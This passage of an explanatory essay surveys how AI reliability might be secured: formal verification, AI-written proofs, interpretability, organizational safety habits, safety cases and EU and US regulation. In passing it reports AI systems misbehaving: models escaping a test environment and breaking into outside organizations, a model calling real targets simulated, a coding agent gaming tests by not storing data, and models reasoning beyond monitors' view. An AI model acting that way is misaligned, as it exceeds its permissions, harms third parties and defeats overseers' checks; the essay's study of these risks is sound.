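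The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and devices. Its developers proved that its 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what the specification requires for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for each line of code.

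Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, that verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. The attempts were part of a project run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

But the original proof assumed that the processor, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly. Such assumptions can be false, and a proof about C code can't rule out a flaw in the processor that runs it. In 2018, for example, researchers revealed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read memory reserved for the kernel.

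CompCert, a verified C compiler, addresses one of these assumptions. Its developers proved that the machine instructions it produces behave as the C program does. They showed that the compiler translates each construct of the language correctly, then extended the result to whole programs, which are built from those constructs (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

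In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with millions of randomly generated programs and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Some were in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. One of these arose because the formal description of a processor omitted a 16-bit limit on a certain number. After the developers fixed these bugs, the researchers found no case in which CompCert produced wrong code, using about six years of computing time. They found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

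In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in three other verified systems, all of them distributed, meaning they run on several computers at once. They found 16 bugs and traced them to false assumptions about things outside the proofs, such as how the network behaved or what the specification should have required.

These results are strong evidence that engineers can remove nearly all the faults from a small program with an exact specification. The remaining faults tend to be in whatever the proof assumes, so a proof doesn't by itself give a failure rate for the whole system.

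### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to bring proofs to AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Russell and Tegmark, who had helped to write the 2016 research priorities, were among them. The proposal has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a **safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
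- a **verifier**, which produces a proof, open to independent checking, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is accurate

Suppose an AI controls power stations on an electricity grid. The world model would contain equations for how supply and demand affect the grid's frequency, with limits on how far demand can differ from the forecast. The specification might require the chance of the frequency leaving its safe range to be below one in a million per year. The verifier would have to prove that the AI's decisions meet this requirement for any demand the model allows.

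A grid can fail even if the AI does nothing, so the specification can limit the *added* risk. Ammann gives this form of requirement as an example. With ε as the largest acceptable increase, it is

P(harm if the AI acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + ε.

The verifier doesn't need to follow every possible future. Sometimes it is enough to find a function *V* that gives each state of the system a number, with these properties:

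- *V* is never negative.
- It is 1 in the starting state.
- It is at least 1,000 in every dangerous state.
- On average, it doesn't rise from one step to the next.

The chance of ever reaching a dangerous state is then at most 1 in 1,000, because a higher chance would push the average of *V* above 1, which the last property rules out. Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale. Finding one for a complicated system is hard, but checking it is much easier. Ammann's programme would therefore use AI for the search, by training a neural network to serve as *V*, and a small, trusted program to check the result.

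### Objections about the world and about harm

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols, not the physical world. He argued that nobody can model the most worrying threats well enough. Proving that an AI will never help to make a dangerous new virus, for example, would require a model of how every possible virus affects the human body, along with precise measurements of the world's present state.

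Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a perfect model of the world is unattainable, but say the proposal doesn't need one. A model needs only enough detail for the task and the harms in question, and it can include uncertainty. If engineers don't know how often a power line fails, the model can allow any rate from one to three failures a year, and the proof must hold for the whole range. Ammann adds a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simple backup controller that can take over if they diverge.

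These answers are good ones for a power grid. Even there, a proof can't give more certainty than people have in its assumptions. If the proof puts the risk of harm at ε or less when the world model is accurate, and the chance that it is inaccurate is δ, then

total risk ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a billion and engineers are 99% sure of their model, they can claim only that the total risk is below about 1%. The true risk may be much lower, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof doesn't show that it is. A monitor and a backup help only if the monitor detects the error before the harm becomes irreversible.

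The other main objection is that nobody knows how to define harm mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a safety specification doesn't have to capture all human values. It can cover one task and forbid more than necessary. For a power grid, it could forbid any frequency outside a narrow range. This is much easier than defining what a good founder does, but it leaves out many harms that matter in general-purpose AI, such as bad advice about a divorce, which engineers have no unit to measure.

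### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple founded the programme. Under its original plan, researchers would combine world models and proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

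The programme has since turned mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine learning, but moved that money to software tools that let large groups of AI agents write and check proofs. It also cancelled a planned funding call for uses in physical systems. Existing projects continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In its latest call, which closed in July 2026, ARIA sought teams to build and verify critical software and other teams to attack it.

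ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to the speed of AI progress. General-purpose models had become good enough that training specialized ones made less sense. ARIA also says that events disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely to be reached in time.

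None of these reasons is a technical failure, and the new plan still includes energy grids and medical devices among its later ambitions. But the programme ends in 2027, and its main demonstrations will now concern software. So it probably won't settle whether anyone can give useful guarantees about powerful AI in the physical world, which is the harder and more important case for the third premise.

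### Proofs that AI writes

Formal verification had long been rare because proofs were expensive. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this, because proofs suit language models unusually well. It doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Less than a year later, this had happened for one kind of proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs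 to see whether it crashes.

The proofs cover 239 of the entry points that fuzzers use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of different inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

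At the seL4 team's rate of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. This exaggerates the saving, since an AI's proofs may be much longer than necessary, and never crashing is a far weaker property than meeting a full specification. But the human labour needed for this kind of proof has almost certainly fallen enormously.

The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler, but they depend on models of RISC-V processors and the Linux operating system. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of processors, which run different compiled versions of the same libraries.

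The libraries can also satisfy the proofs and still give wrong answers. A program that opens photographs could show the wrong photograph every time without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs, which break the unstated rules for how software should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed all its tests.

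### Proofs of the wrong thing

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that verifies software, describe two ways AI gets this wrong.

One is to prove something about a different program. When researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a widely used program, in a formal language, it essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of a well-known paper on the method Etcd uses. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the program.

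The other is to prove a statement that doesn't mean what people intended. In one test, researchers gave an AI the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (it is actually 9 × 5, or 45). The AI translated the step into the language of Lean, a popular proof checker, but declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In another study, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

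The mathematics blog Xena gives a simpler case in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A short version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this at once. But an AI system proved a theorem about finite groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

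People can therefore leave the proof to a machine, but they still have to understand what it proves. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions. The programme is developing ways to help people inspect these, such as showing people surprising cases that a specification allows.

### Why this doesn't verify a network's judgement

A language model runs on ordinary code, and an AI could prove that this code multiplies the right numbers in the right order without crashing. The proof would show that the computer runs the model correctly, but not that the model gives good medical advice. The quality of the advice depends on the model's weights, and nobody has stated exactly what good advice is for every patient.

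Yao's Enumeration Paradox is that people use machine learning for tasks whose rules they can't fully write down, but making the result safe would take examples covering every rule, which they could produce only if they knew the rules. Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. The argument explains why nobody can prove that a general model always behaves well. But it doesn't show that the model will behave badly, since a system can learn a rule that its teachers can't state. Most people, for example, can recognize sarcasm without being able to define it.

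Yao also argues that even with a specification, verification is coNP-complete. This means roughly that one harmful answer refutes a claim of safety, but in the worst case no known way to confirm the claim is much faster than checking every input. Three hundred yes-or-no inputs have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. However, the problems engineers face are often unlike the worst case. No method can decide for every program whether it will crash, but Claude proved the answer for parts of 123 libraries. Exact methods also work on small neural networks, such as those used to avoid aircraft collisions. For large models, the lack of a specification is therefore a more basic obstacle than the amount of computation.

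Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by verifying what surrounds the network. Ammann describes a system with a main controller, which could be a neural network, a monitor and a simple backup controller. If the monitor lets the network act only when the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards, engineers can prove that the whole system stays safe, within their model of the world, even if the network makes terrible decisions. The payroll rule for the AI founder is a simple version of this. This approach is the most promising use of proof for transformative AI, but it covers only dangers that people can specify for the monitor to check.

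### Looking inside the network

Byrnes's colleagues also relied on a deep understanding of how their devices worked. For neural networks, the closest equivalent is interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how those parts together produce behaviour.

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team has found it difficult to completely explain a model's mechanisms, and now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses monitors based on tools that do this, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line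 of defence.

Lindsey gives a practical reason for the change. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers also need to look inside models to find out why they misbehaved, as in the July incident.

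Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Two leading groups have thus turned away from full explanation, at least for now. Full explanation may still be possible, but their change makes it unwise to count on having one before transformative AI arrives. A monitor that detects bad behaviour as it happens is useful when there is time to intervene. But it can't predict behaviour in advance, whereas the solar probe's models predicted before launch how the device would behave in the corona.

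Researchers' partial understanding of language models is still improving. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons are often easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as programs trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. In models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone who tested only the models' answers could have concluded that it was gone.

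## Organizations, standards and law

Tests, proofs and monitors prevent harm only if somebody acts on the results. A monitor may detect that an AI agent is attacking a stranger's computer, but the agent will carry on unless someone sees the alarm, believes it and has the authority to stop the agent. The reliability of an AI system in use therefore depends partly on the organization that runs it.

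In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's automated defence system, Aegis, correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them, as an attacking jet might. More accurate radar would not have prevented this mistake. Dietterich recounts in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019) that the US Navy completely changed how it trained Aegis crews and adopted many practices of high-reliability organizations.

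### Habits of high-reliability organizations

In the 1980s and 1990s, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied how nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid avoid accidents. In 1999, Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarized the findings as five habits.

One is *preoccupation with failure*. People in these organizations assume their system can fail in ways nobody has seen, so they study near misses and encourage everyone to report mistakes. When a seaman on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in, the crew sent the planes in the air to bases on land until somebody found the tool. The next day the seaman received a commendation at a ceremony on deck.

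*Reluctance to simplify interpretations* means considering several explanations instead of settling on one. Managers hire people with different backgrounds, rotate their jobs and have reviewers argue against the accepted view. Before the CrowdStrike outage, such a reviewer might have asked what all the successful patterns had in common, which was a wildcard in the last field.

*Sensitivity to operations* requires a small group who always know what the system is doing and keep checking whether its known inputs explain its behaviour. Security staff at the UK AI Security Institute did something like this in July 2026, when unusual data transfers led them to discover Mythos 5's attack.

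*Commitment to resilience* means practising for surprises, including ones that no procedure covers. For example, a hospital that regularly rehearses working on paper can keep treating patients when its computers fail.

The remaining habit is called *under-specification of structures*. Whoever knows most about a problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank, and news of an anomaly spreads through the whole organization instead of up a fixed chain. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can suspend flight operations without asking a superior.

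The evidence that these habits cause reliability is limited. The researchers chose organizations with good records and looked for what they had in common, so their work can't show how often organizations with the same habits fail. Good habits in one part of an organization may not spread to another. The USS John McCain was also an Aegis ship, and it hit another ship in 2017 after its crew misunderstood a slider.

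### Dietterich's conclusions for AI

Dietterich wants people and AI to form high-reliability organizations, in which the AI would monitor its own behaviour, its human team and its surroundings for anomalies. It would consist of several different models, so that one model's error is less likely to be critical, and it would have enough information about its own expertise and that of its operators to send each problem to the right person. Like any member of such an organization, it could halt operations. This power is sensible in a warehouse but riskier in an aircraft, where stopping can be more dangerous than carrying on.

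He also concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization can't be highly reliable. His example is face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events to catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were wrong. There were about 180 alarms per event, few enough for a team to check each one before anyone makes an arrest. If the same software ran in an officer's body camera during an armed confrontation, the officer would have no time to check, so the same error rate would be far more dangerous.

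### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresees. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack to recover.

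At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Other instruments suggested that there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was minor or understandable, but together they caused the accident.

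Perrow thought that better management couldn't solve this, because a system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs people on the spot to use their own judgment but also needs everyone to follow central orders immediately. Adding safety devices can also backfire, because each one makes the system more complex. For example, CrowdStrike's Falcon, which caused the outage, was a security program.

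Researchers who studied aircraft carriers replied that crews do manage both. They follow the chain of command in routine work and defer to whoever has the expertise when things get busy. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. Those weapons had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but he found a series of close calls and thought the record fitted Perrow's theory better. In one close call, in 1979, a computer fed a simulated Soviet attack into the live warning system. Mythos 5 made the reverse mistake in 2026, when it described real targets as simulated.

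### Which theory fits AI

AI companies differ from the organizations in the original studies in ways that support Perrow's argument. A carrier's crew works with aircraft that change slowly and that engineers understand well. AI companies release new models every few months, and nobody can fully explain how those models work.

AI-run operations could be even worse. Suppose AI agents handle a retailer's orders, prices and payments, making thousands of decisions a second. The system would be complex because the agents respond to each other's outputs, and tightly coupled because a mistake can spread before anyone reads an alert. If the agents are copies of one model, they would also lack the variety of viewpoints that high-reliability organizations work to maintain.

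However, AI can do some kinds of monitoring better than people can. No human team could have read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned after its models broke into outside systems. Agents can also report every anomaly without fear of embarrassment, if their training makes them report honestly.

Tight coupling is also partly a choice. The retailer could limit how much any price changes in an hour, hold large payments overnight and try new models in a tenth of its shops first. These measures slow the business down, but they give people time to notice a mistake and stop it spreading. Perrow's theory therefore fits AI operations built for maximum speed, while good habits are more likely to prevent accidents in slower ones. The two theories lead to similar advice in the worst cases. Perrow wanted society to abandon technologies, including nuclear power, whose accidents he thought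 would be catastrophic and unavoidable, and Dietterich would keep AI out of places where no organization could make it safe.

### Six dimensions of an adequate project

High-reliability organizations learned their habits partly from accidents, but an organization can't rely on that if the first accident is irreversible. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* describes what an organization would need in that case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote it in 2017 for a colleague who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. The right-hand column of the table gives answers a leading company might offer today.

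| Dimension | What the project needs | A company's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in control, including the board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is | An independent board committee will review our safety work |
| Research closure | It can keep dangerous code and ideas secret | We don't publish our best models' weights |
| Strong operational security | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without an unusual effort | We have a security team and restrict access to the weights |
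| Commitment to the common good | Leaders and staff are credibly committed to the good of humanity, now and in the long term | Benefiting humanity is our stated mission |
| Alignment mindset | Someone who can devise new, deep safety measures has control of the technical work | We employ alignment researchers and test models before release |
| Resources | It is a year or more ahead of less cautious rivals | We have billions of dollars and some of the world's best researchers |

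Yudkowsky would probably reject most of these answers. He wrote that a mission statement isn't enough to show commitment to the common good, and that an adequate lead would be two years. OpenAI and Anthropic release comparable models within months of each other, so neither has that lead. He considered the alignment mindset the hardest to achieve, because people who lack it can't easily recognize who has it.

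Yudkowsky's standards follow from his forecast that, for at least a year, anyone who obtained the code could remove its safety measures and destroy the world. Someone who doubts this forecast has much less reason to demand secrecy. He also wanted a project to share information only with those who need it, which conflicts with the habit of spreading news of anomalies widely. A company can partly resolve this conflict by publishing what went wrong but not the code.

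Even if Yudkowsky was right about the danger, the six dimensions would also be hard to use as a standard, because a regulator needs criteria that an inspector can check. Yudkowsky said he knew of no clear instructions for acquiring an alignment mindset that didn't depend on particular people, and thought a new project would essentially have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares.

### How to build a safety case

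Engineers in several dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with the main claim and the conditions it covers, then list the hazards, which are states or events that could lead to harm. For each hazard, they make a narrower claim and give evidence for it. Reviewers then look for reasons each claim might be false.

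Suppose an airline wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions, change bookings and pay refunds. Its main claim might be that the agent is acceptably safe for these tasks, in English, for customers who have logged in. A short outline could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds the fare or goes to a different card | Conventional payment software blocks all others, and engineers have verified the rule | The agent finds another way to make payments |
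| Nobody can change a stranger's booking | The login system gives the agent access to only one customer's bookings | Someone steals a password |
| The agent misstates the airline's rules in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations | 3,000 realistic test conversations without an error | The rules change, or real customers ask different questions |
| Staff can stop the agent and repair its mistakes | In drills, staff switch it off within five minutes and restore old bookings | A customer has already missed a flight |

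The outline shows where the airline relies on the model's judgment. The claims about refunds and bookings would hold even if the model behaved terribly, as long as the other software works. The claim about the rules depends on the model and on a limited number of tests. Even if that claim holds, almost ten customers a day could receive wrong information at 10,000 conversations a day, so the airline might also promise to honour whatever the agent tells them. Air Canada had to pay damages for this kind of error.

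A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. A safety case therefore needs reviewers who want to find its flaws and have the power to reject it.

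### Methods that carry over badly

Khlaaf argues that AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance. In particular, many equate safety with the system doing what people intend, whereas safety engineers also ask what harm a system could do while working exactly as intended. For example, a self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn. Under a separate safety requirement, it must not cross into a lane if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply.

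Some safety methods don't work for neural networks because they were designed for hardware. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list each part, how it can fail and what happens next, using measured failure rates. A neural network has no parts whose separate failure rates would explain a bad medical answer. Engineers don't rely on such rates for conventional software. They choose a target based on the danger involved, such as a safety integrity level, and use stricter development methods for stricter targets. Khlaaf points out that many of these methods, including comprehensive testing and formal verification, don't transfer to learned models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

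The term "red teaming" can mislead. In cybersecurity, it means a realistic attack that tests whether an organization can detect and respond to an intruder. AI developers often use it to mean trying to get harmful answers from a model, which is useful but doesn't show whether anyone at the company would notice a real attack.

Safety cases can still be useful for AI despite these problems. The airline could write a persuasive one because it limits what the agent can do and who can use it. A safety case for every use of a general-purpose model would have to cover too much. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular design of aircraft and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general.

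### What gives safety arguments force in aviation

An aviation authority must accept an aircraft maker's safety argument and certify a new design before airlines can carry passengers in it. This works only if the authority is independent of the maker. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing had not fully explained to the regulator how powerful its new flight-control software had become.

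Authorities also learn about failures whether or not companies want to publish them. American aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, including flight control failures. The board investigates independently of the airlines and the FAA. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for smaller mistakes, and the FAA usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

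Finally, authorities can ground aircraft. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing changed the software and the agency reviewed it. Such a delay is expensive, which gives every manufacturer a reason to take the regulator's questions seriously.

AI has only some of these arrangements. The most detailed public accounts of Mythos 5's attack came from the institute that ran the test and the company that made the model, and neither was a disinterested investigator. Grounding also works less well for models whose weights people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall those copies.

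### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most important binding law on AI reliability. Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and the courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults and resist attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it.

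Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no failure rate. It requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and technical standards will supply more detail. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists the suitability of a system's accuracy thresholds among the questions that require judgment in context rather than a yes-or-no check.

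Companies also don't have to comply yet. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems put on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their designs change significantly, although developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An unreliable hiring program that a company sells before December 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years if its design stays much the same.

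### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Separate rules for general-purpose models already apply. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against attackers and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the Commission can demand information, test a model itself, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers when discussions aren't enough.

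The EU AI Office may be too small to use its powers often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organization Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The rules face their first serious test over events in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three outside organizations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a report that the AI Office demanded more information after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,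 2026).

The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but Stanciuc notes that legal experts had questioned whether the Act applies that broadly. The answer matters for transformative AI because a capable model can do harm before it is released. Aviation has no such gap, because even an experimental aircraft needs official permission to fly.

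### The White House accord and Congress

The United States has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published the dates that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

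| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

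The controls address a problem that occurred in the summer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." But Stan points out that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. An auditor hired and paid by a company is also less independent than an aviation regulator, and can't stop a release.

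Binding rules may follow. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy run a program to evaluate advanced AI and would bar developers from deploying their systems if they don't comply with it. This would be a step towards the power that aviation authorities have. A law could also place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as some regulators keep inspectors at nuclear plants. But according to Levy and Perl, the United States had enacted no binding federal AI legislation by early 2026.

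### Whether any rule sets a reliability threshold

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Limit on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation certification | Binding | One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for the most critical functions |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Law, but not yet applicable | An "appropriate level" |
| AI Act rules for general-purpose models | Binding | No number |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No number in the published commitments |
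| Bills before Congress | Not law | None in force |

None of the AI rules now in force sets a measurable limit on how often a system may fail. The AI Act does set a numerical threshold for general-purpose models, but it measures the computation used in training. Developers whose models exceed 10²⁵ computing operations face stricter duties on systemic risk. Levy and Perl also found no measurable limit on failures in the American and Chinese approaches or in the Council of Europe's treaty on AI.

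There are reasonable arguments against setting a numerical limit on AI failures. A single limit would make no sense for both a hiring program and a medical device, and a limit of one failure in a billion would achieve little if nobody could check whether a system met it. Aviation's limit doesn't apply directly to code either, but it determines how strict the development process must be. AI regulators have neither such a limit nor a development process with a long record of producing reliable software.

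Levy and Perl propose separating the political decision from the technical one. A public authority would first announce an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it covers. Engineers would then use the RoMA method to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass if that bound did not exceed the acceptable probability. Companies could no longer decide for themselves how much risk the public should accept.

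They demonstrate the idea on an automatic braking system, where it is fairly clear what counts as a failure. For a general-purpose agent, the authority would have to set a separate limit for each use, such as paying refunds or prescribing drugs, and prohibit dangerous uses that nobody has assessed. An agent that passed could still give way to an attacker or pursue the wrong aim, because RoMA tests for neither.

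## Whether high reliability will come without deliberate work

No AI rule now in force limits how often a system may fail, so developers mostly decide for themselves how reliable to make their products. The fifth premise holds that the necessary reliability won't come without deliberate work. This is worth debating if it means that developers will have to do more than competition and the pursuit of capability would lead them to do. Taken literally, it is trivial, since even fixing a crash that annoys customers is deliberate.

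### The case for reliable AI by default

Customers want reliable AI. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people worldwide in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. A company whose agent books the wrong flights will lose business to more reliable rivals. An agent that needs constant checking also saves its owner little time, so developers who want to sell autonomous agents have to make them dependable.

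Many errors are also failures of ability. If a model misquotes a long contract because it lost track of the text, a better model won't make that mistake. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared 21 language models and found that, among those able to learn a task from examples in the prompt, larger ones generally withstood more tampering with the prompt. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable agents generally acted more safely on long computer tasks, though capability alone did not make them safe.

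Gradual deployment lets people find faults while the harm is small. Suppose a bank lets an agent handle 1,000 refunds before it allows a million. A fault that affects one refund in 100 will show up about ten times in the first stage. A fault that affects one in 100,000 probably won't appear until the second stage, but it will affect only about ten customers before the bank considers a larger role for the agent.

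Finally, AI models already find flaws in software, write patches and prove that programs won't crash. If they remove faults faster than developers add them, software will become more reliable even if nobody sets out to meet a higher standard.

If these arguments are right, AI's reliability will rise with the value of what people entrust to it, because they won't entrust it with more until it is reliable enough.

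### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Both also worked on the study that found reliability improving more slowly than accuracy, so they don't assume that capable AI will automatically be reliable. They argue that unreliable AI will spread slowly. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they think the need for safety already strictly limits how fast AI spreads in high-stakes uses.

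One review examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because nobody can foresee how a complex model will behave in every situation. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads could be only somewhat larger than the one before.

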